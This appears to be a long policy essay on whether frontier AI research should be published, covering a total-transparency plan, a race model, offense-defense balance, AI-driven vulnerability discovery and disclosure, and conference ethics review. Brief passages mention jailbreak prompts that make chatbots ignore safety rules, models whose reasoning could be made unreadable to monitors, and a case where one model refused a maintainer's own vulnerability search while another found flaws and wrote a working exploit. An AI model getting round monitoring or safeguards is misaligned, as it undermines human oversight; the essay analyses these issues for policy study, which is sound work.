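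Cotra also thinks total transparency would make rules much easier to enforce. A regulator who relies on company reports has to define every forbidden practice precisely, or companies will find a way around the definition. If everyone can watch the research, the rule can be a general principle, and researchers at competing companies have the expertise and motive to point out when somebody violates its spirit. But this motive is strongest when one company breaks a rule that the others obey. If a dangerous practice is profitable for all of them, none has much reason to complain, so academics and non-profits would have to notice it.

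Cotra's argument is persuasive partly because METR already does the kind of outside auditing that total transparency might make less necessary. She doesn't expect total transparency to happen. She thinks the likely result is a more limited system built on third-party audits, and that this would make it harder to know whether anyone can trust the most powerful AI systems.

### Why publishing everything might slow the race

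Today's models often write out their reasoning in ordinary language, and many researchers value this because people can check it for signs of trouble. A company might still build a model that reasons in numbers people can't read, if it expected an advantage or feared that a rival would do it first. If all research were open, rivals would see the new design immediately and could copy it, so the company would gain no lead from making its model harder to monitor.

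In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the Texas A&M University economist Gan works out this reasoning mathematically. Gan imagines three laboratories that each divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Safety gets a fixed 5%. The analysis covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If each laboratory devotes half its computing power to capability research, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

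Each laboratory tries to maximise its payoff:

U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

H is the total danger accumulated by all three laboratories, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the number of months the laboratory takes, and r is a monthly discount rate of 0.25%, which makes later success worth slightly less. B is the value of the business if it survives. Π is an extra commercial prize for the market leader, and p is the laboratory's chance of winning it. Each month of head start multiplies the laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08.

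Going slower reduces the danger because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability. Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces H. A laboratory will accept the delay only if V is large enough to make up for what it loses by waiting:

- **If one rule binds all three laboratories,** the delay costs them only the discount, so they accept it when V is at least r, or 0.25%.
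- **If they act separately but speed doesn't affect the prize,** V must be at least 3r, or 0.75%. One laboratory's haste endangers all three, but it counts only its own loss.
- **If they race for the prize,** V must be at least 3r + 2κπ, or about 8.3%. Here κ is 0.075, the advantage from each month of head start, and π is 0.5, the prize's share of the total value at stake.

If every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, all three work from the same knowledge and finish together, so none can improve its chance of winning the prize by doing more research. This removes the largest term, 2κπ. Publication also corrects the smaller distortion. A laboratory that does more research brings the shared finishing date forward, and raises the shared danger, by a third as much as if all three had done so. Each laboratory therefore compares danger with delay as the whole industry would,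 and the threshold falls to 0.25%.

| What the laboratories do | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race in secret | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Keep secrets, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Publish everything at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Most of the improvement comes from removing the contest. Making each laboratory take account of the whole danger then lowers its research from 0.33% to 0.06% and halves the remaining risk. In this model, splitting the prize equally would produce the middle row's result without publishing anything, and a law limiting every laboratory's research to 0.06% would produce the bottom row's.

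The exact percentages deserve little confidence. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the racing laboratories would choose 50%, so the 50% is an input. The tiny shares in the other rows also depend on how dangerous the period is assumed to be. If a race has a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, full publication leads to a research share of 0.72%, twelve times as high. The model also gives the laboratories no income from customers along the way, so it leaves out much of what an actual company would consider.

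Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that delay makes AI safer. If safety researchers learned nothing from extra time, laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule, because a longer wait would only mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems. The second is that publication is complete and immediate. A company that published three months late would have a three-month head start, and one that kept some of its research secret would again have a private reason to hurry. The model also leaves out foreign laboratories, which could read everything without publishing anything.

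This explains why the model seems to contradict Bostrom's fear of a closer race. He was thinking of teams that share most of their ideas but can still win by a few months. Publication removes the motive to race only if no team can win. A policy that fell well short of that might bring the teams closer together and still leave them a reason to race.

### Lost secrets and a lost lead

Total transparency would destroy some of the most valuable trade secrets in the world. In their reply to Krier, the plan's proponents accept that it would greatly reduce AI companies' profits and their incentive to invent new algorithms, which they call "a feature, not a bug". An algorithm can't be withdrawn once it is widely known, so they would rather have fewer new ones. That position is consistent with wanting AI to develop more slowly, but it will not persuade anyone who doesn't want that. It also has a drawback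 for people who do, because companies would have less commercial reason to look for safer algorithms too, and governments or charities might have to pay for that work.

The United States would also give up much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, estimates this lead at four to eight months. The project replies that the agreement would restrain both countries, so a lead would matter less. It also thinks American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, in which case China may be able to steal many of the secrets anyway. This reduces what the United States would lose, though the secrets would still be easier to find in a public archive than by spying.

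The authors expect the leading companies and much of the US government to oppose the idea. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at only 5% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### Secret projects

A government that wanted to cheat could read all the published research and use it in a hidden data centre. Plan A relies on controlling computer chips to prevent this. Only a few companies design and make advanced AI chips, and most of the chips are in data centres too large to hide easily. Inspectors would trace the rest through customer records and move nearly all of them to monitored sites. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the missing 1.5%.

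If the world had 20 million chips, even 1.5% of them would be 300,000. How long it would take to build dangerous AI with that many depends heavily on how efficient the published algorithms are, and efficiency tends to improve. An AI system that needs a giant data centre today might one day need only a university's computers, and inspections could then no longer enforce the agreement. The plan would therefore limit the search for better algorithms and make most progress by adding chips, because inspectors can count chips.

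This part of the case therefore depends on the estimate of a decade, which is not solid. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the project's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain. If the true figure were three years, filtered transparency would look much more attractive, since it gives a secret project less to work with.

### A finding that is itself dangerous

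Plan A includes an example of a dangerous discovery. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way to build AI that keeps learning on the job. The method would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety tests, which examine a model before release and rely on it changing little afterwards. Companies and non-profits around the world notice the result at once. American experts want to ban the method but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue until they agree to ban it.

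The blogger 1a3orn, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, welcomes more public knowledge of how companies train AI but objects that the agreement has no procedure for settling such a dispute. 1a3orn argues that it guarantees both governments will see the problem but then leaves them to threaten each other. One of the agreement's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better institution if somebody designed one, and thought even the loose version would be better than the present situation.

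This reply addresses who decides, but not when they decide. By the time the presidents agree on a ban, everyone who wants the method will have it, including any secret project. The ban still has some value, because it can stop companies from using the method in monitored data centres.

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld would raise the same difficulty. If the companies had found them in one of Plan A's research data centres, the models' written reasoning, including the attack, would normally have gone into the open database. The plan allows companies to keep a small amount of other sensitive information closed, and an exception for attacks on widely used software or encryption would be sensible. But somebody would have to spot each dangerous finding before anyone requested it. That would probably require holding back all new results for a while, which would give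 the company a head start on its rivals. Even a well-designed exception would bring back some of the secrecy that total transparency is meant to end.

### What one country could do alone

Unlike mutual inspection of data centres, publishing all research does not require an agreement between the United States and China, because Congress could order American companies to do it. But the argument from racing would be much weaker if only American companies had to publish. American laboratories could no longer get ahead of one another, but Chinese laboratories could use everything they published and keep their own improvements private. The AI Futures Project itself considers total transparency less desirable for the United States alone than as part of a deal. However, one of Plan A's authors said in the discussion of the reply to Krier that the deal could also work with more limited forms of transparency.

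Cotra's argument is stronger if it leaves out China. A country could require its AI companies to accept embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. They could look into a surprising finding without having to justify the question first. But there would still be few of them, and they could not discuss what they saw with everyone who might understand it.

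For a single country, the AI Futures Project suggests opening only part of the research. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, on safety research and publish the results. They would also publish the code, apart from approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Auditors would see everything and make sure companies did not use the exceptions to hide capability improvements.

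The requirement to publish means the regulator doesn't have to decide whether each experiment is really about safety. A company could still use this computing to make its models more capable, but it would pay the full cost and its competitors would get the results free. But researchers may avoid testing their company's best methods if they have to publish the code, and safety research on outdated methods is less useful. The project would therefore start with about 5% of computing, which would do no great harm even if companies used it all on capabilities, and raise the share only if the published work improved safety.

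## Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

If all research were fully transparent, attackers and defenders would see nearly every new finding at the same time. The danger depends on which group gains more. Supporters of open publication expect defenders to gain more, while people who would withhold dangerous findings expect attackers to. Each side is right about some findings.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, tried to work out what determines whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Their framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a finding could help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

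### The factors on each side

Publication adds little to attackers' power if they could have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another. Many researchers would add that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument, because if every team reasons that way, every team publishes. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is good advice for a conference or a government that sets one rule for everybody, but it is less convincing for a single laboratory whose silence would have no effect on its rivals.

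To use published research, attackers must also notice it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. A paper that comes with working code is much easier to use than one that only explains an idea. Research meant for defence can help attackers too, since describing how a detector works also helps them evade it.

The people who gain most from a publication are those skilled enough to use the finding but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe say these people are in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. A new idea mainly helps strong teams that had almost reached it, code helps weaker teams, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

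How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. A warning about a single hidden flaw among thousands can be very valuable, while a warning about an obvious danger gives them no new information. The benefit also depends on how many people work on a fix, whether an effective fix is possible, and how fast it spreads. Shevlane and Dafoe's examples differ most on the last two factors.

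| What someone publishes | Is there a good fix? | How does the fix spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in software that people download | Usually, within weeks | Often by automatic update |
| A flaw in a website | Usually | At once, when the owner changes the code |
| A way to make a new virus | Only for some viruses; HIV had no vaccine | Through treatment or vaccination, if either exists |
| A way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up master keys | By hand, one building at a time |
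| A way to enrich uranium | No, since nothing protects a city well against a nuclear bomb | It cannot |

The researcher who published the master-key attack in 2003 came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal. That custom had developed around weaknesses that engineers can repair cheaply. Locksmiths, whose own custom had developed around metal locks that cost more to fix, accused him of irresponsibility.

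### Why AI may be less like software

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI researchers were making a similar mistake. OpenAI had described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Its critics also borrowed from that field. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and published the code, arguing that attackers could easily build their own and defenders needed to study the threat. Aaron Gokaslan, who made a version of GPT-2 with a fellow master's student at Brown University, pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

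These arguments assume that defenders can use the time and the knowledge. This is often hard with AI, because a system that imitates people exploits human habits rather than flaws in software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, a useful habit that a software update can't remove. Warning the public has a drawback too, since people who learn to doubt what they hear may start to doubt things that are true.

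Detectors only partly solve the problem. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the team trained the detector on many of them. A detector for fake voices would have to monitor telephone calls, which is expensive and intrusive, and it would sometimes flag real callers. Publication may also add little for defenders that are large technology companies, because they are likely to have the relevant insight already.

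Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They supported this with examples and reasoning, not measurements. The conclusion fits some AI findings much better than others. A prompt that makes a chatbot ignore its safety rules is similar to a website flaw, because one company runs the chatbot and can change it for everybody. The same prompt used on an open-weight model is closer to the master-key problem, because thousands of people have their own copies and each would need fixing separately. When AI systems look for security holes in ordinary software, the defence is to patch that software.

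### A worked example

This example uses illustrative figures and defines expected harm as the share of attackers who have the knowledge multiplied by the share of systems left unfixed. A score of 1 would mean every attacker could attack every system.

| Decision | Attackers who have the knowledge | Systems left unfixed | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the finding | 30% | 90% | 0.27 |
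| Publish, and owners fix 80% of systems | 100% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Publish, and owners fix 30% of systems | 100% | 70% | 0.70 |

Publishing is better in the second row and much worse in the third. To break even, publication has to lead owners to fix 73% of systems, leaving an unfixed share of 0.27.

That threshold depends heavily on how many attackers would know the technique anyway. If 80% would, withholding leaves a harm of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and publication is better once owners fix more than 28% of systems. If only 5% would, owners must fix more than 95%. Two people can therefore reach opposite conclusions about publishing solely because they have different estimates of how quickly attackers would find the technique themselves.

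The table also assumes immediate repairs. Suppose instead that 10% of systems are safe in the first month after defenders learn of the flaw, 45% in the second and 80% in the third. The finder could warn defenders privately and publish in the third month.

| Decision | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| Tell nobody | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
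| Warn defenders, publish in month 3 | 0.27 | 0.165 | 0.20 | 0.635 |

Immediate publication now does twice as much harm as silence over the three months. It does 0.07 less harm than silence in each later month, so it takes another year for the totals to become equal. Warning defenders first is better than either, because repairs begin while most attackers still know nothing.

On these figures, warning defenders and never publishing would be better still, reducing the harm in the third month to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. But private warnings seldom reach every owner of a vulnerable system, and owners may ignore a warning that nobody else can see. If private warnings lead to repairs on fewer than a third of systems, publication does less harm in the end.

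The warning can also leak. If a leak raises the share of attackers who know from 30% to more than about 42% in the first two months, warning defenders does more harm over the whole period than telling nobody. The case for coordinated disclosure therefore depends on how fast defenders make repairs and how little attackers can learn from the warning.

### How fast defenders repair software

Software provides the best evidence on repairs because people have reported and counted its flaws for years. Researchers follow a long-standing convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). The delay gives developers time to write the patch and users time to install it.

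In April 2026 Anthropic put this system under great strain with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than earlier models at finding security flaws. The company gave it to about 50 organisations, rather than to the public, so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join. This warned defenders first, but gave them the tool and not just a list of flaws. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic also provided $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security projects.

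Anthropic used Mythos and other Claude models to search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) gives figures as of May, and Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) gives later ones.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
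|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Patched by the software's maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws. They had released 532 patches since May, or about 23 a week. At that pace they would need nearly four more years to patch the other 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

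The situation is probably better than the 12% figure implies, because many of the reports were recent, some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and some flaws can do so little damage that maintainers will leave them alone. But the dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a repair, and many users may not have installed it. The share of vulnerable computers that were safe could therefore have been well below 12%.

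Finding a flaw has become much easier than repairing it. A repair requires someone to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is, and write a patch that does not break anything else. In May Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos took an average of two weeks to patch, and that some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

The programmer who maintains radare2, a tool for taking software apart, writes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) that he asked Anthropic to scan the project and received 372 reports in the middle of the night two weeks later. He found no false alarms among them. He maintains the project's more than one million lines of code alone, as a hobby, and its policy is to fix and disclose every known flaw within 24 hours.

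Companies that repair their own code can be far quicker. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in one version of Firefox. According to pancake, this took more than 100 developers about two months. Customers of another Anthropic product used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in Anthropic's whole programme by November. Some of the difference may be because the flaws were easier, but Anthropic attributes much of it to companies being able to fix their own code without waiting for a volunteer.

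Even a finished patch may not protect anyone. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, describes flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main code but not in its released versions. Attackers can read the fix and work out the flaw while users still run the vulnerable version. In the worked example, this is close to publishing with almost nothing fixed. Hurried fixes can also cause problems. Górny (2026), a packager for the Linux distribution Gentoo, writes in *The next circle of security hell* that people are doing all they can to patch a flood of reported flaws and may sometimes be making things worse.

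Shevlane and Dafoe used software as their example of a field where fixes are easy to make and spread quickly. That is still true of a large company with automatic updates, but no longer of a popular project that one person maintains. If Anthropic had published all 5,087 flaws in early November, it would have given attackers several thousand that nobody had repaired.

One factor in their framework is the effort available for repairs, which money can change. After website outages in October 2026, Quintin (2026) called for more support for open-source software in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, pointing to PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70% of websites. Paying maintainers would make it safer to disclose flaws in their software on the usual schedule.

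### How soon other people find the same thing

Slow repairs are a reason to withhold details of a flaw only if attackers would not find it anyway. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that they would. When he led the security team for the programming language Go, he told new members to treat private reports of flaws as precious. He now thinks AI models are as good as almost any security researcher, and attackers can run them too. Keeping a report confidential therefore protects users much less than it did.

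However, Valsorda also says that the main bottleneck is now deciding which of the flaws a model flags are real, and that attackers probably have the same difficulty. This weakens his conclusion, because a confirmed report would do that work for them. It may still be worth keeping the report private, even if the flaw is already on attackers' long list of suspected flaws.

Attackers also need a model that is good enough at finding flaws. In April Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in finding them. If he was right, confidentiality became much less valuable during the autumn, while the backlog was growing.

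Some attackers do not wait for publication. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) cites figures for the average time between a patch and the first attack, which fell from about 63 days in 2018–19 to minus seven days by 2026. On average, attacks now begin a week before the patch. The figures include only flaws that somebody attacked. They suggest that when attackers do exploit a flaw, they often do so before it is patched, but they do not measure what share of all secret flaws attackers already know.

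#### Copies of GPT-2

The disputes over GPT-2 in 2019 were partly about how long OpenAI, which began withholding the full model in February, could keep it secret. Crootof (2019) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* on 24 October that Connor Leahy had already independently replicated the full model, and that the two Brown students had also published their version to show that withholding GPT-2 was futile. The secret therefore lasted at most about eight months against people with far fewer resources than OpenAI.

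Leahy had planned to release his copy but decided against it, to help establish norms for responsible release. Replication therefore didn't automatically lead to publication, and his restraint prolonged OpenAI's for a while. But a policy that relies on everyone who replicates a model withholding it will not last long, and the students released theirs.

The people who made these copies had OpenAI's paper to work from, and rebuilding GPT-2 from a paper is much easier than inventing it. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that many people can recreate a model from a paper, but very few outside the field could have had the paper's original ideas. The delay might have been longer if OpenAI had never disclosed GPT-2. The people who made the copies were also skilled enthusiasts and students, so the eight months is a poor estimate of how long a typical spammer would have needed.

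#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result from October 2026 is a better test of independent discovery. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which a solver must set n switches on or off to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule lists positions for three switches and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its listed position. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps, which soon becomes impossible as n grows. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every method needs exponentially many steps, at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero.

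On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm takes about 2^(c · n log log n / √(log n)) steps, where c is a constant. As n grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of n, which the hypothesis had ruled out.

Anthropic released its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis soon after OpenAI released one. *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (Самойлова, 2026) reports that the two companies reached the result independently. If OpenAI had kept its result secret, it would probably have gained little time over Anthropic.

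Within weeks, both companies again reached the same result, proving that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, according to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026). They had also separately found the weaknesses in cryptography that they withheld in December. When two laboratories apply models of similar ability to the same well-known problems, neither should expect to be the only one with a discovery for long.

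But the companies made these discoveries with models that nobody else could use. Anthropic's ability to match OpenAI within days is weak evidence that a criminal gang, or even a good university, could do the same. The worked example depends on the share of attackers who have the knowledge, which would not rise if both companies kept a dangerous finding to themselves. The reported cases are also a biased sample, because nobody writes about the results that only one company has found.

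Outsiders absorbed the published refutation quickly. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable. OpenAI had asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the effort to understand and check it, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. They prepared a clearer version before the announcement. By 28 October, two days after the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted proofs meant to be simple.

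This complicates partial release. A team might publish a dangerous method in a form that only a few experts can follow, hoping that its difficulty will keep out less skilled attackers. But Shevlane and Dafoe warned that publication often leads to further work that makes a method easier to apply, and here that took two days. The experts who simplified the proof might have been more cautious about a practical attack, but they had no reason to hold back in this case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm in OpenAI's paper does no better than trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

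### Whether news of a result is enough

People who withhold a method often still announce that it exists, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their cryptographic findings. The announcement can help others, who learn from it that the search is worth the money and may also learn where to look.

Suppose an attempt on a hard problem costs $5 million. A company that estimates its chance of success at 2% should try only if a solution is worth at least $250 million to it. If news from a rival raises that estimate to 50%, the solution need only be worth $10 million.

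Something like this happened in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time, meaning that quantities such as its speed grow without limit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on the subject with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge for almost a year. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, according to the software developer Simon Willison, and rumours began to spread.

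Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI set a new internal model to work on the remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, after its researchers heard that two had been solved. The effort used roughly 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars. A week later, OpenAI announced a proof that such a breakdown can occur.

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that their work had influenced the proof but acknowledged that the methods were similar. Both claims could be true, since a strong model might find the same natural route without help. But even on OpenAI's account, a rumour that other people had solved such problems was enough to start an expensive search, which succeeded within days.

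The unit-distance problem provides weaker evidence. OpenAI had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős, open since 1946, about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that Anthropic's staff then gave the problem to isolated copies of Mythos, which also solved it, often by a different route. The staff knew that the problem was within reach of AI and therefore worth trying. Measuring how much that knowledge mattered would require knowing how often Mythos solves equally difficult problems that nobody has yet solved.

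News about a security flaw can be more directly useful, because it narrows the search. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, who maintains the web server library cohttp, received a private report of a flaw that could let visitors read files they shouldn't see. Before studying the details, he asked an AI agent to look for problems in how the code handled file paths. Claude Fable refused for safety reasons, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent wrote a working attack in under a minute.

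He then posted a fix publicly so that other programmers could review it. Within about ten minutes, his website received requests trying the same trick. He concluded that automated systems were watching for fixes and turning them into attacks. That is plausible, but scanners send websites this kind of request all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. His experiment with DeepSeek is better evidence because it shows directly how little an attacker needs to be told.

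An older experiment that he cites measured how much a hint helps an attacker. In 2024 Fang and colleagues tested an agent based on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. It successfully attacked 13 of them (87%) when given a published description of each flaw, but only one without the descriptions. A description reveals much more than a rumour does, and 15 flaws is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

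Models have improved so much since 2024 that the gap has probably narrowed. Mythos found thousands of flaws without being given a description of them. A hint still saves an attacker from searching the rest of the program, but it matters less to one with the resources to search all of it. News of a flaw, like publication, is therefore most dangerous in the middle range, where attackers could find the flaw if they knew roughly where to look but otherwise would not.

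These cases suggest that warnings should be vague and that repairs should follow them quickly. It would also help to deliver a repair to users before publishing it. Madhavapeddy notes that Google has been building small, frequent updates into its software to get fixes to users quickly. The maintainers of cohttp cannot do this because they don't control the computers that run it. When a project like theirs posts a repair for review, it also reveals the flaw.

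### The data that would settle the question

Most of this evidence consists of single cases, and people tend to repeat the striking ones. To decide whether publication helps attackers or defenders in a given field, researchers would need to measure how long someone else takes to discover a withheld result and how quickly defenders make repairs after learning of it.

To measure how long it takes others to rediscover a withheld finding, laboratories could record when they made each discovery, when another team made it, and whether that team had heard anything about it beforehand. They would have to include the findings that nobody has rediscovered. Suppose a laboratory withholds 100 findings, and others rediscover 30 of them within a year, after an average of four months. Four months would be far too short an estimate, because nobody rediscovered the other 70 during that year. For GPT-2, a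 useful record would include when each copy first worked and what it cost to train.

Anthropic has already collected some of the data that researchers need to study rediscovery. Its dashboard includes a dated list of 7,349 hashes, one for each flaw that it has reported or plans to report. Once the company reveals a flaw, anyone can compare Anthropic's date with the dates of other people's reports. Anthropic also says that some of the flaws it confirms had already been reported. A count of these duplicates by age and severity would be direct evidence about rediscovery.

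The overlap between two searches can give a rough estimate of how many flaws exist. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in a program, and 20 are the same. The second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 500. A third team of equal skill would have about a 20% chance of finding any particular one. The estimate tends to be too low because both teams find the easy flaws, but it addresses Stamos's question of whether the supply is finite. Repairing a flaw does more good when there are few, because attackers will soon find the same ones as defenders and have few others to use. When there are a great many, attackers seldom find a flaw that a defender keeps secret, and repairing it leaves them plenty of others.

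Attackers do not report what they find, so duplicate discoveries among honest researchers can only approximate what attackers know. Investigations of break-ins could supply some of the missing evidence by showing how long an attacker had been using a flaw before anyone reported it.

Repair rates are easier to measure but need separate figures for each field. For software, the useful figure is the share of computers running a repaired version after 30, 90 and 365 days, with volunteer projects counted separately from companies. For cryptography, it is the share of connections that have moved to a new method. For faked voices, researchers could count how many banks still accept a voice as proof of identity. Researchers could then test Shevlane and Dafoe's claim that people repair social weaknesses more slowly than software.

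With both measurements, the worked example could use real numbers. Suppose attackers in some field find 20% of withheld results within a year, and owners fix 60% of systems within a year of publication but 10% without it. After a year, withholding leaves a harm of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and publishing leaves 1 × 0.4 = 0.40. If attackers find 70% instead, withholding leaves 0.63, so publishing is better.

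An experiment could also measure the effect of publication. A company with thousands of patched but undisclosed flaws could choose at random whether to publish each one 30 or 60 days after its patch, then compare how many attacks each group attracts and how quickly users install the patches. Both delays are close to the 45 days that the industry already accepts, and the company could leave out the most dangerous flaws.

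## Who should decide: researchers, companies or governments

Nobody has most of those measurements yet, so for now someone has to judge dangerous findings case by case. Researchers can do this through their conferences and journals, and companies can judge their own staff's findings. Governments have occasionally tried to judge everyone's.

### Impact statements and ethics review

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began to require every paper to include a broader impact statement discussing the good and bad effects the work might have on society. Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate group of ethics reviewers.

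Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the broader impact statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, often by declaring the question not applicable, as NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. The share was 25% for theory papers and 1% for papers on the social side of machine learning. Authors tended to write more about benefits than harms. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

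NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement in 2021 and instead gave authors a checklist that encouraged them to discuss negative effects. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found that only 32.9% of that year's papers discussed their effects on society. They read a random sample of 231 of these discussions. In 11% of them, authors proposed a way to reduce a harm, and in 2% they had carried one out.

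Checklists have not improved much since. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied the forms authors filled in for EMNLP 2025, a language technology conference. They found that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, and that 45% of the explanations for "no" answers were poor, either very brief or empty. Some of the dismissals must be right, since a paper on splitting sentences into words is hard to misuse. But when many authors fill in the form carelessly, it does not help reviewers identify the rare paper that poses a serious risk.

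### How many papers NeurIPS has rejected

In 2020 NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions and sent 13, all with strong technical reviews, to its ethics reviewers. NeurIPS rejected four of them on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition of changes, such as removing a problematic dataset. Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021) complained that outsiders could not tell what criteria NeurIPS had used, and warned of a fine line between rejecting unethical work and rejecting questions one dislikes.

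Ethics chairs described the next two years in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) and *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022). NeurIPS (2023) published the later totals.

| Year | Papers sent or flagged for ethics review | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | Four rejections, seven conditional acceptances |
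| 2021 | 265 of 9,122 in the main track | One rejection, eight conditional acceptances |
| 2022 | 474 of 10,858 | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four dataset papers |
| 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | Not reported |

These numbers are small partly because NeurIPS wanted the process to educate authors rather than police them. They are also weak evidence about dangerous findings, because most of the problems ethics reviewers dealt with concerned how researchers obtained their data, whether their models were biased, or whether they respected people's privacy. In 2021 reviewers flagged only 52 papers for harmful applications. Some papers described attacks on working systems whose owners had received no proper warning, a problem much closer to this dispute.

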